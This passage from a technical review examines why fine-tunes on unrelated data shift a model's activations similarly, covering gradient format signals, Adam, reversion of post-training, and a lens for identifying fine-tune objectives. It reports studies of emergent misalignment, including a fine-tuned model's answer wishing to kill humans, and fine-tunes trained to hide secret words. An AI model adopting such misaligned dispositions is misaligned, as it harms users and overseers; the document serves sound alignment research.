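Researchers can test such effects directly by adding a direction to the activations (steering) or removing it (ablation). Nghiem and colleagues steered models along their trait directions when choosing which layer to read. They used another model to score whether the answers changed as intended, with 0.5 meaning no net effect. Average scores at the chosen layers ranged from 0.52 for Mistral to 0.69 for LLaMA, so the trait directions had some influence on LLaMA's answers and almost none on Mistral's. The team didn't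 report steering with the shared shift itself.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports much stronger effects for four directions per layer that separate reckless from cautious speakers. Removing them from a fine-tuned model's activations during generation reduced misaligned answers by 36%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Adding them to the starting model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45%. These directions came from contrasting prompts, so the results don't establish what adding or removing a shift shared by arithmetic and medical fine-tunes would do.

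The random directions in that ablation are also a weak control for the effect of large coordinates. Four random directions out of 5,120 typically hold less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, so removing them barely changes the activation. If the shared shift lies along coordinates with large activations, removing it could disrupt the model simply because it removes much more of the activation. A fairer control would remove other directions that hold the same share of squared length in the starting model's activations.

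## What different training sets have in common as training signals

Training on arithmetic and on medical advice adds similar constant vectors to a model's activations only if the two sets of error signals add up to similar vectors. This could happen because the answers share a format, length or tone, or because they all differ from what the starting model would have written. Answer format has the best support, but the experiment that supports it most strongly also found almost no agreement between datasets with different formats.

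### What the error signal measures

Fine-tuning usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. At the model's output, the error signal for one token is

g = p − y

where p lists the model's probabilities for all possible tokens, and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Averaged over many examples, y becomes the frequency of each token in the training data. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, derive a matching result for a simplified model with fixed internal features. The signal at the first step equals the difference between the next-token probabilities in the fine-tuning data and those in the pretraining data.

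Two datasets therefore give similar training signals if they differ from the model's predictions in similar ways, even on different subjects. Suppose an answer can begin with a friendly opener such as "Sure", a plain opener such as "The", a number or the name of a drug. On arithmetic questions, the model gives these the probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), while their frequencies in the training answers are (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0). On medical questions, the probabilities are (0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.2) and the frequencies are (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4). Training pushes the model along (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0) for arithmetic and (−0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.2) for medicine. These directions have a cosine of 0.93 because both mainly shift probability from the friendly opener to the plain one.

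If the model had given the plain opener a probability of 0.8 and the friendly one zero, the cosine would be only 0.5. So the agreement depends on the starting model as well as the data. If the answers were random samples from the starting model, the average error would be zero and the two datasets would share no signal.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula from Ren and Sutherland for how one training step on a prompt x with answer y changes the predictions for another prompt x′:

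Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the error signal, K measures how much a change made for x carries over to x′, and A converts changes in the model's scores into changes in log-probability. In the earlier single-layer calculation, the dot product h_t · x corresponds to K.

### Answer format

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) separated format from content by shuffling labels. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model mT5 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering "True" or "False". With the answers shuffled, the model could learn little except that every answer is one of these two words. The cosine similarity between the gradients from the shuffled and real data was about 1 at the start of training and fell to about 0.2 after 400 steps.

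The format spread to unrelated tasks. After 300 steps, 90% of the model's answers to general-knowledge questions were "True" or "False", although each prompt included an example of a proper answer. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to requests for German translations were also "True" or "False". A two-word format is an extreme case, but it shows that learning a format can change a model's answers to almost any input.

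That experiment used one dataset. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients between datasets. The researchers took questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and code, and wrote each in seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: true/false or yes/no, four-option multiple choice, and JSON (a structured data format).

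Gradients from single examples are noisy, so the team corrected for this. They divided the average cosine between datasets A and B, ĉ(A, B), by the datasets' internal consistency:

corrected cosine = ĉ(A, B) / √(c_A c_B)

Here c_A is the average cosine between different examples within A. If examples within each dataset have an average cosine of 0.2 and examples from different datasets have an average cosine of 0.08, the corrected cosine is 0.4. This estimates the cosine between the datasets' average gradients, which is the relevant quantity when many error signals are summed.

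Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, while those from the same benchmark in formats from different classes had a corrected cosine of about zero. Format mattered more than task in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from four families, and from early pretraining checkpoints to chat models. The team left out the gradients of the tables that convert between tokens and vectors, so shared answer words couldn't raise the similarity through those tables.

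The same data show no sign of a gradient signal common to all training sets, which is a problem for any explanation meant to cover them all. The 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a benchmark nor a format class had an average gradient cosine of −0.001, and no pair exceeded 0.03. However, as the earlier calculation showed, nearly orthogonal weight gradients can still shift activations in similar ways.

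Arithmetic solutions and medical advice are both prose answers of several sentences, so their formats may be similar enough to matter. Kim and colleagues tested mostly one-word answers, so their results can't show whether they are.

Format is a plausible explanation for Nghiem and colleagues' result because of where they read activations. They wrapped each neutral prompt in the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and read activations at the last token before the answer. The model is about to produce its first word at that point, so if fine-tuning changed how answers open, the change should show up there. Readings from the middle of the prompt would help show whether the agreement extends beyond that last token.

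Format can account for most of the gradient even when a model no longer needs much training to follow it. *Amuro and Char* (2024) reports that matching the evaluation format to the fine-tuning format was crucial for early pretraining checkpoints but mattered less once further pretraining had made the model better at following instructions.

### Length and frequent words

Long answers have more similar gradients than short ones. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the squared norm of individual gradients lay along the average gradient for the same kind of data. The share was 1.6% for instruction data with a median answer of 33 tokens, 10% for mathematics solutions with a median of 159, and 43.8% for reasoning traces with a median of 4,826.

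To test length more directly, they cut the same reasoning traces short. The share was 3% at 256 tokens, 17% at 1,024 and 42% at 4,096. Averaging alone would produce much of this rise. If each token's gradient is a common vector plus independent noise, averaging over four times as many tokens cuts the squared noise to a quarter. A share of 3% at 256 tokens would then grow to about 11% at 1,024 and 33% at 4,096. The remaining increase suggests that long traces are also more alike than they would be under this simple model.

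These figures compare examples within one kind of data, so they show that a long-answer dataset has a strong average gradient, but not that this gradient matches another dataset's.

Answer length does transfer between tasks, however. According to *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), fine-tuned models often write answers whose length falls between the starting model's usual length and that of the training data. Training on a code dataset with answers about as long as those in GSM8K raised GSM8K accuracy by 9.4 points, while training on arithmetic with much shorter answers raised it by 3.6. Length could produce a shared shift if all the datasets had shorter answers than the model usually gives, or all had longer ones, but datasets that differ in this respect should push the model in opposite directions.

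The same reasoning applies to frequent words, which occur in every dataset but contribute to the average error only if they appear in the data more or less often than the model predicts. Altaf's updates correlated at most modestly with word frequency, so word frequency is probably a small part of the explanation.

### Measurements at the first training step

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) measures how the first step of fine-tuning affects behaviour on unrelated questions. For each test question, it pairs a misaligned answer with an aligned one of similar length. The "margin" is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The paper then computes the cosine between the first training step on a dataset and the weight change that would raise the margin fastest. A positive cosine means the step makes misaligned answers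 more likely relative to aligned ones.

| First step on | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| The misaligned test answers themselves | 0.0734 |
| Insecure code, answers shuffled between prompts | 0.0317 |
| Benign chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Insecure code framed as educational | 0.0179 |
| A random direction | 0.0000029 |

The table averages over 195 pairs of answers. The main tests instead average over 75 groups of related prompts, which gives 0.0233 for benign chat and 0.0192 for insecure code.

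A cosine of 0.02 is well above chance for a model with over ten billion weights. The random direction's cosines varied by less than 0.00001 from one pair of answers to the next, and even training directly on the misaligned test answers reaches only 0.0734. So every real text tested made misaligned answers relatively more likely, and benign chat did so more than insecure code.

Only a small part of the effect depends on what the data implies about the author's intent. Across prompt groups, the readings for insecure code and its educational version correlate at 0.99 and differ by about 7% of their shared baseline. The baseline also makes real differences harder to see. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that gradients from two contrasting code datasets are often orthogonal or opposed after their common mean is subtracted, though the subtraction itself pushes the two groups towards opposition.

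The experiments do not establish what the shared baseline consists of, and all the measurements come from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The shuffled data keeps the words, length and format of insecure code but breaks the link between question and answer. It raises the margin more than any other ordinary training text tested, so the baseline doesn't depend on the answers making sense.

One candidate for the shared training signal is the difference between the starting model's style and that of any other text. If the aligned test answers resembled the model's own writing, almost any training might make them less likely. The study's later experiments count against this version, because the log-probability of the aligned answers rose by 62 to 84 natural-log units under every fine-tune on a mixture of topics and when single-topic fine-tunes were merged.

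Another version of the style explanation is still possible. Perhaps almost any fine-tuning makes text from other fine-tunes more likely, and the misaligned answers have more room to rise because the starting model usually assigns them lower probability. Misaligned fine-tunes wrote both the aligned and misaligned test answers, so neither set is in the starting model's style. A benign mixture of four topics raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115 units, almost as much as a harmful mixture did (128 units). The author did not test this explanation.

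These results are also weaker evidence of shared directions than they seem. A step with a cosine of 0.02 has 0.04% of its squared length along the margin's gradient. Two such steps could both raise the margin and still have a cosine of 0.0004 with each other. The finished weight updates of three misaligned models had even lower cosines with the margin's gradient, between 0.0028 and 0.0037, so the first step is a poor predictor of where training ends.

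### How Adam treats small gradients

The first-step measurements use only the sign of each gradient entry because Adam's first step discards the magnitude. A gradient of 0.001 therefore moves its weight as far as a gradient of 1.

Replacing each gradient entry with its sign can greatly increase the agreement between gradients from different datasets. Suppose two gradients share 100 entries of 0.5, and each also has one entry of 10 where the other has 0. Their cosine similarity is 25/125, or 0.2. With signs only, the cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99.

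Taking signs can also reduce the agreement between two gradients. If they share the large entry but the 100 small ones are unrelated, their cosine falls from about 0.8 to 0.01. Adam therefore favours a shared signal only if that signal is spread over many weights.

Later in training, for an entry with average g and standard deviation σ, Adam's average step is roughly proportional to

g / √(g² + σ²)

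Adam takes nearly a full step for a small gradient that hardly varies, but only a small step for a larger one that keeps changing sign. Features that every example shares, such as a format, are more likely to produce consistent gradients than the content of individual answers. Consistent with this account, Blank and colleagues found that a hidden preference spread under Adam but not under plain gradient descent, though their finding concerns only one trait. No published comparison appears to measure how closely the directions of unrelated fine-tunes match under each optimiser.

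Some training methods, unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, also include steps that lower the probability of some answers, and these steps may add another common signal. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an unlikely answer moves probability towards whichever answer was already most likely. The starting model therefore largely determines where that probability goes.

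### Do gradients stay in a small subspace?

Gradients from different datasets might agree because the starting model confines them to a few directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that, after a short period of training, gradients lie mostly in the few directions along which the loss curves most sharply. Lee and colleagues found that 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variance among gradients from long mathematics solutions. Each gradient's position along the strongest direction correlated at 0.86 with the gradient's magnitude, and at about 0.6 with both the length of the text and how unlikely the text was under the model. Correlations with the type of mathematics problem were at most 0.16.

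However, most of the gradient can lie along directions that contribute little to learning. For example, the loss L = ½(100a² + b²) has gradient (10, 1) at a = 0.1 and b = 1, so 99% of the gradient's squared length is along a. A step with learning rate 0.03 moves a to −0.2, which raises the a term of the loss from 0.5 to 2, and moves b to 0.97, which lowers the b term from 0.5 to 0.47. Song and colleagues saw this pattern in real networks in 2024, and *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives conditions under which it occurs.

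The 2018 study also found that the gradient's direction within the subspace looked random, so the sign of any shared movement must come from the data or a nonlinear effect.

### Does the generic change come first?

If format and style dominate the early gradients, a model might change in generic ways first and learn what is specific to its data later. The shuffled-label experiment supports this order, and so does the margin in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When that model was fine-tuned on insecure code, its margin had risen by 37.4 units after 20 steps and by only 39.5 after 375. The first-step readings predicted which prompts would move most by step 20 about as well as by step 375.

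Luo and colleagues found a related order in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sentences that used only some of its rules. The models stopped using the missing rules for neighbouring symbols first and the missing higher-level rules later. When three alternatives remained for each symbol, each level took about √3, or 1.7, times as long as the level below.

Trait-space drift is also quick. In Nghiem and colleagues' runs, movement along PC1 built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off by step 10 with full fine-tuning. They measured only every ten steps, so the order of any changes within the first ten is unknown.

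Harmful behaviour appeared early in those full fine-tunes too. Of their 468 checkpoints, 382 exceeded the team's danger threshold, an average of more than ten out of 13 per run. So these runs don't show a long generic phase followed by a harmful one.

Schreiber and Goldstein, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026), seem to find the opposite. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became broadly misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs that produced broad misalignment, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment.

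The comparison with secure code removes most of the generic change, so "late" here describes the effect specific to insecure code. It also describes when the effect became statistically detectable, and a slowly growing effect can begin much earlier. Step counts are also misleading because the runs used different batch sizes. In DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the affected models, the last safe checkpoint came at step 8, after 1,024 examples at 128 per step. Nghiem and colleagues' 60 LoRA steps covered about 960 examples, at about 16 per step. Misalignment that is late relative to the coding task may therefore be no later than the trait-space drift, although the models and learning rates differ.

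Other cases contradict the simple order more directly. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned, on average at only 38.6% progress. In two runs on insecure code, answers to a truthfulness test worsened at 5.9% and 0% progress, before the model had learned much of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the order depends on how closely the training data resembles the behaviour being tested. The small difference between insecure and educational code, visible at the first step, likewise shows that specific signals begin before the generic ones finish.

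Very long training also changes models in a different way. In the artificial-grammar models, internal representations of the missing rules lasted long after the models stopped using them, then slowly decayed. Steps of size η in a constant direction cover a distance D in D/η steps, whereas steps in random directions typically need (D/η)². Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time for a steady change and quadruple it for random drift. Luo and colleagues observed both patterns, which suggests that accumulated noise caused the later decay.

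Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, made this decline happen earlier. In full fine-tuning, it also initially pulls every copy of a model in the same direction, whatever the data. This pull is probably negligible in short runs, because with a decay coefficient of 0.01, it moves a weight of 0.02 only 1/5,000 as far as a full Adam step does.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

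Most published comparisons change the topic, the format and the answer style together. Researchers could separate the causes by keeping the same arithmetic and medical questions, changing one other factor at a time, and measuring all mean activation shifts on the same neutral texts.

| Change | Expected result if that factor causes the agreement |
|---|---|
| Put one dataset's answers in JSON and leave the other's as prose | The two shifts agree much less |
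| Make one dataset's answers longer than the model's usual answers and the other's shorter | The two shifts agree less, or oppose each other |
| Let the starting model write the answers | The shared component almost disappears |
| Replace Adam with plain gradient descent | The shifts agree less, even when they are equally long |
| Start from the pretrained model instead of its chat version | The shared component weakens or changes direction |

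Answers written by the starting model would be especially informative. If researchers sample them from the model's unaltered probabilities, the average error signal at the first training step is zero, so any early shift the two datasets share would have to come from noise or the optimiser.

Wang, Si and colleagues also reduce the influence of format without rewriting the data. They first train a short sequence of artificial input vectors, which mostly learns the format, then fine-tune the model with that sequence attached and remove it afterwards. When asked for a summary, their model answered "True" after ordinary training on true/false questions, but wrote a sentence after the two-stage training. If format causes the shared component, two-stage training should make it smaller.

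## Whether the shared shift undoes earlier post-training

Most of the fine-tunes compared so far started from instruction-tuned models, which had already been through post-training. That stage turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Further training on almost any data might partly undo it, which could produce the shared component. The main axis in Nghiem and colleagues' trait profiles fits this idea, since it mostly represents lower harmlessness and helpfulness.

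Let p be the mean shift from post-training, meaning the instruction-tuned model's average activation minus the pretrained model's on the same texts. If later fine-tuning undoes post-training, its mean shift should have a positive cosine with −p. If the mean shifts of two fine-tunes each have a cosine of ρ with −p and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is ρ². A modest amount of undoing therefore explains little of the agreement between fine-tunes. A ρ of 0.3 gives a cosine of only 0.09 between them, while a ρ of 0.9 gives 0.81.

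### The reversion direction

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether the shared shift undoes earlier post-training. It hypothesizes that large early training phases create a dominant pattern of behaviour, and that later alignment training moves the model only a short way from it. If so, fine-tuning on harmless data would tend to move the model back toward that pattern.

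The researchers define a reversion direction, v_rev, from the model's training history. Nobody can observe the dominant pattern directly, so v_rev points towards a "witness" that stands in for that pattern. In the simplest version, the witness would be an earlier checkpoint, and v_rev would be that checkpoint's average activation minus the aligned model's. If the checkpoint were the pretrained model, v_rev would point along −p.

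In the main experiments, the activation shift's cosine with v_rev rose from 0.429 after the first update to 0.647 by step 20, then levelled off and was 0.648 at step 100. If the shifts from two fine-tunes each had this alignment but were otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other would be about 0.42. That is a substantial overlap, but 58% of each shift's squared length would still lie in directions other than v_rev.

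The researchers then blocked movement along v_rev during fine-tuning. Harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance, which suggests that this movement contributes to the loss of safety. The final cosine with v_rev was −0.211, whereas exact blocking would have left it at zero, so the model ended up slightly further from the witness than it began. This push in the opposite direction could explain some of the drop in harmfulness. The paper doesn't claim that v_rev is the only direction that matters for safety.

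The statistical baseline is weak. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile of cosine similarity for random directions, but in 4,096 dimensions that percentile is only about 0.036. If anisotropy confined both vectors to about 50 dimensions, the percentile would be 0.33. In seven dimensions, close to the effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts measured across all of Llama's layers, it would be 0.79, which is above even a cosine of 0.647.

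Random weight noise would be a better baseline, as it would for the shared component. It could also show whether almost any damage to the weights moves activations along −p. If so, the direction would not depend on the fine-tuning data.

### Erosion of alignment after harmful training

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier alignment. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and a copy of the instruction-tuned model trained on insecure code. In one example, a user asks what the model would wish for, and the answer is a wish to kill dangerous humans. The pretrained and insecure-code models assign very similar probabilities to the answer's tokens, while the instruction-tuned model gives the answer a much lower probability.

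After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model strongly favours words such as "help". The other two models spread their predictions more widely, with likely next words including "control" and "erase". This is consistent with a return to pretrained behaviour, but also with any training that made the model less certain, because spreading probability more evenly makes the answers that post-training had suppressed more likely.

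Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause broad misalignment, but the same code doesn't have this effect when the user in the training data requests insecure code for educational purposes. If all further training eroded alignment equally, both datasets should have caused misalignment. Erosion could still be part of what fine-tunes share, with harmful data adding a specific effect.

Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned fine-tunes with the pretrained model question by question. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the harmlessness scores of all seven fine-tunes differed significantly from the pretrained model's. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, so the pretrained scores account for only about 9% of the variation. Even this may overstate how much pretrained behaviour the fine-tunes share, since some questions are harder than others for any model to answer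 safely. If fine-tuning simply returned models to their pretrained behaviour, fine-tunes on different datasets would also have nearly identical scores on each question, but the team did not find this.

### Alignment directions in the weights

If later training reversed alignment training, its weight updates should lie mostly in the directions alignment training used. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested for this overlap in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the pretrained weights from the aligned weights and found the strongest directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. For both datasets, the strongest alignment directions accounted for no more of the new updates' squared length than random directions did.

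These directions affected behaviour more than random ones did. Keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay along them improved accuracy more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Doing the same with the harmful update generally made the model more harmful than using random directions did, though the difference was sometimes small. When the team kept three quarters of the directions in Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness on a five-point scale was 3.66 for the strongest alignment directions and about 3.55 for random ones.

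Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Removing the alignment directions from that update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. They conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions, and that safety is entangled with other learning. They also found that activations for harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions. A shared shift that reduces refusals is therefore not necessarily specific to safety.

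These results don't rule out reversion in activations. The overlap measure ignores sign, so it can't distinguish reversing alignment training from continuing it, and a tiny part of a weight update can account for most of the activation shift. The prompt comparison also doesn't measure how fine-tuning moves activations relative to −p.

Fine-tuning can restore a model's earlier behaviour without restoring its earlier weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers changed a model's behaviour by editing its weights along a chosen direction, then fine-tuned it. The old behaviour came back, but the fine-tuning update had little in common with the reverse of the edit. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but these changes were mostly at right angles to the original pattern.

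Whether activations seem to have reverted after fine-tuning can depend on the texts used to measure them. Suppose the weights that write along one direction are (1, 0), so the input (1, 1) produces an output of 1. An edit sets the weights to (0, 0), and the output falls to 0. If fine-tuning then changes them to (0, 1), the output for this input is 1 again, although the new weights are perpendicular to the original ones. The input (1, 0) also produced an output of 1 originally, but its output is still 0 after fine-tuning.

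### Benign training without a return

Benign fine-tuning doesn't seem to weaken everything that post-training taught. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests before benign fine-tuning and 79% afterwards, a difference within the noise. On questions about self-interest, 95.6% of its answers were aligned before and 96.6% after. Harmful fine-tuning lowered that rate to 84.5%.

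*Objective Matters* (2026) reports similarly small changes in narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy after training LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K. Most were within the margin of error at small and medium training budgets. A penalty for departing from the starting model's predictions almost eliminated the changes, but it limits every kind of drift, so this result doesn't identify their cause. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that training an instruction-tuned model on plain question-answer pairs steadily changes its behaviour and worsens its reasoning. Drift here means distance from the starting model, so the model may not be moving back toward its pretrained state.

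In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved or misbehaving AI systems, then gave them all the same post-training. To measure misalignment, they asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action when told they were an AI.

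| Pretraining data | After pretraining | After post-training | Change if the model reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | Rise |
| Web text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 27% | Large rise |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 12% | Slight fall |

The team then trained post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept their post-training levels of misalignment, which is strong evidence against the idea that any long fine-tune brings back pretrained behaviour.

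The choice of data may have contributed to this result, however. The models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in pretraining and post-training, and the Python examples came from the same family of datasets as their post-training data, so the extra training may have resembled a continuation of post-training more than a new task. The team also measured only behaviour, so activations could have moved part of the way back without changing which action the models chose.

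Another of their results counts against the idea that emergent misalignment is simply the erosion of earlier post-training. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training. If the harmful training only uncovered pretrained behaviour, models whose pretrained behaviour was much better should have become less misaligned.

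### Rapid reversals and lasting traces

In other experiments, alignment did reverse quickly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, took pretrained models, trained them briefly on Alpaca so that they could follow instructions, then trained them to give safe answers and finally unsafe ones. Safety fell rapidly to its earlier level, however long the safety training had lasted. Misaligned models also lost most of their misbehaviour after a few steps of benign training.

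Huang and colleagues explain this with an equation for S, the probability of an aligned answer. In a simplified case with one-token answers and no interaction between different tokens, a training step changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S)(R + D)

R = −S Σ a_i² + (1 − S) Σ b_j²

Here a_i is the model's probability of giving a particular aligned answer, given that its answer is aligned, and b_j is its probability of giving a particular misaligned answer, given that its answer is misaligned. The driving force D depends on whether the training data looks more like the model's aligned or misaligned answers. The rebound force R depends only on the model's current predictions.

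Suppose S is 0.9 and there are ten equally likely misaligned answers. If the model has only one aligned answer, such as a fixed refusal, R is −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If it has ten equally likely aligned answers, R is only −0.08. A model with one fixed refusal should therefore lose its alignment much more easily.

The rebound force, R, comes from the part of the error signal that lowers the probability of whatever the model now predicts. R has no term for the pretraining data, so it pushes the model away from its current state but not towards any particular other state. If the current state is strongly aligned, this can look like a pull towards pretraining.

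To test the prediction about narrow answers, the researchers trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, whether the next stage used unsafe answers or ordinary Alpaca data. The Alpaca result comes closest to showing that benign training erodes safety. But these models had also trained on Alpaca before their safety training, so the last stage may have restored the effects of the first.

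Reversed models also retain traces of their safety training. For Gemma 2 2B, the team took models whose safety had returned to its level before that training and measured the probability they assigned to the earlier safe answers. The average log-probability per token was −1.38 for the model without safety training and −1.04 for reversed models that had received 1,024 steps of it, which makes each token about 1.4 times as likely on average.

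The second stage could account for some of this increase by making similar text more likely. It is less clear why that stage would make the figure vary with the length of the safety training, as it did, with a value of −1.15 after only 128 steps of safety training. Models with longer safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster. A simple pull back to pretraining explains neither pattern. These findings concern probabilities and behaviour rather than activations, but they suggest that a later activation shift needn't exactly reverse an earlier one.

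### The direction of the assistant character

If fine-tuning undoes post-training, it might move a model away from its usual assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found an activation direction for this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations over the answers into one vector per role, and did the same for the model's default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the default vector minus the average of the role vectors.

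In the middle layer of each model, this axis has a cosine of more than 0.71 with the first principal component of the role vectors, which is the direction along which the roles vary most. The default assistant lies close to one end of that component. Steering a model away from the assistant end makes it more willing to take on other identities.

The cosine between this axis and the mean shift of a benign fine-tune would show whether the fine-tune weakens the assistant character. But the axis partly predates post-training. When Lu and colleagues passed the instruction-tuned Gemma's answers through its pretrained version, they found nearly identical principal components. In pretrained models, steering along the axis promotes helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. Post-training seems to place the default character at one end of an existing direction, so a fine-tune could move a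 pretrained model along the same direction.

### Starting from a pretrained model

If the shared shift comes from undoing earlier post-training, fine-tunes of a purely pretrained model should lack the component along −p, because that model has no post-training to undo. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version on the same set of unrelated datasets, using the same prompt format. They would measure the mean shift of each fine-tune on the same neutral texts and compare it with −p.

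The sign of the cosine with −p matters because fine-tunes can agree with each other without undoing post-training. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on questions and answers teaches it some of what post-training would have taught, so its activations may move along +p. Suppose fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned model have a cosine of 0.6 with −p, and fine-tunes of the pretrained model have a cosine of −0.6. If the fine-tunes are otherwise unrelated, any two from the same starting point have a cosine of 0.36 with each other, but only those of the instruction-tuned model are undoing post-training.

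No published study appears to have run this test on activations. The closest evidence is from Xu and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained models on benign data and got shifts that seem to agree only weakly between subjects. We would expect weak agreement if the shared shift undoes post-training, but it could have other causes, and there are no matching fine-tunes of instruction-tuned models to compare against. For harmful training, Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study found signs of emergent misalignment in a pretrained model. If that is right, broad misalignment can arise in a model that has no post-training to undo.

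Researchers would also have to choose the pretrained model carefully, because some released "base" models have already had some alignment training. Huang and colleagues excluded Qwen3-8B-Base from their safety tests for this reason. As a complementary test, researchers could give several copies of one pretrained model different kinds of post-training, then fine-tune them all on the same unrelated data. If the shared component in each copy pointed opposite to that copy's own post-training shift, the undoing of post-training would be a much more convincing explanation than a direction fixed by the pretrained model.

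## What a shift reveals about one particular fine-tune

Researchers can often work out the subject of a model's training data from its mean shift alone, even though fine-tunes have much in common. The strongest evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, in which a language-model agent identified the broad objective of 30 out of 33 narrow fine-tunes. It used a method that needs only the original model, the fine-tuned model and some unrelated web text.

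### The Activation Difference Lens

The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, starts from the five middle-layer mean shifts described earlier, one for each of the first five token positions. It turns each shift into words in two ways and also uses the shifts for steering.

The simpler readout, the logit lens, treats the mean shift δ as if it were the model's final activation:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(δ))

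Here norm is the model's last normalisation step, W_U is the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are those the shift points towards.

The other readout, Patchscope, uses the fine-tuned model to put the vector δ into words. The prompt lists a few words, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with λδ, where λ sets the vector's length. The pattern makes the model likely to repeat whatever that position represents, so its next-token predictions describe δ. The researchers tried 30 values of λ and had another language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of tokens. Because the example words also influence the predictions, they used three versions of the prompt and kept only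 tokens that ranked high in all three.

To steer the fine-tuned model, the researchers add αδ to its activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They set α to roughly the highest value that keeps at least 80% of test answers coherent.

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the steered joke involved "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and the steered joke promoted high-growth stocks. Across the models and types of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant at the best position.

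The lens rescales each shift to the usual length of an activation before using Patchscope or steering, so a readable result doesn't mean the shift was large.

### How often the lens identifies the objective

Relevance counts depend on a grader that has been given the training objective, so the team also ran a blind test. They gave the lens results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tune's purpose. It could send a limited number of questions to both models. Other agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead of the lens results, and could send up to 50 questions. A separate model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

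| Agent | Questions allowed | Broad objective identified (grade 2 or more) | Detailed description (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 33 fine-tunes covered seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. Because some training sets were used on several models, the fine-tunes have only twelve distinct objectives, and the 91% isn't based on 33 independent cases.

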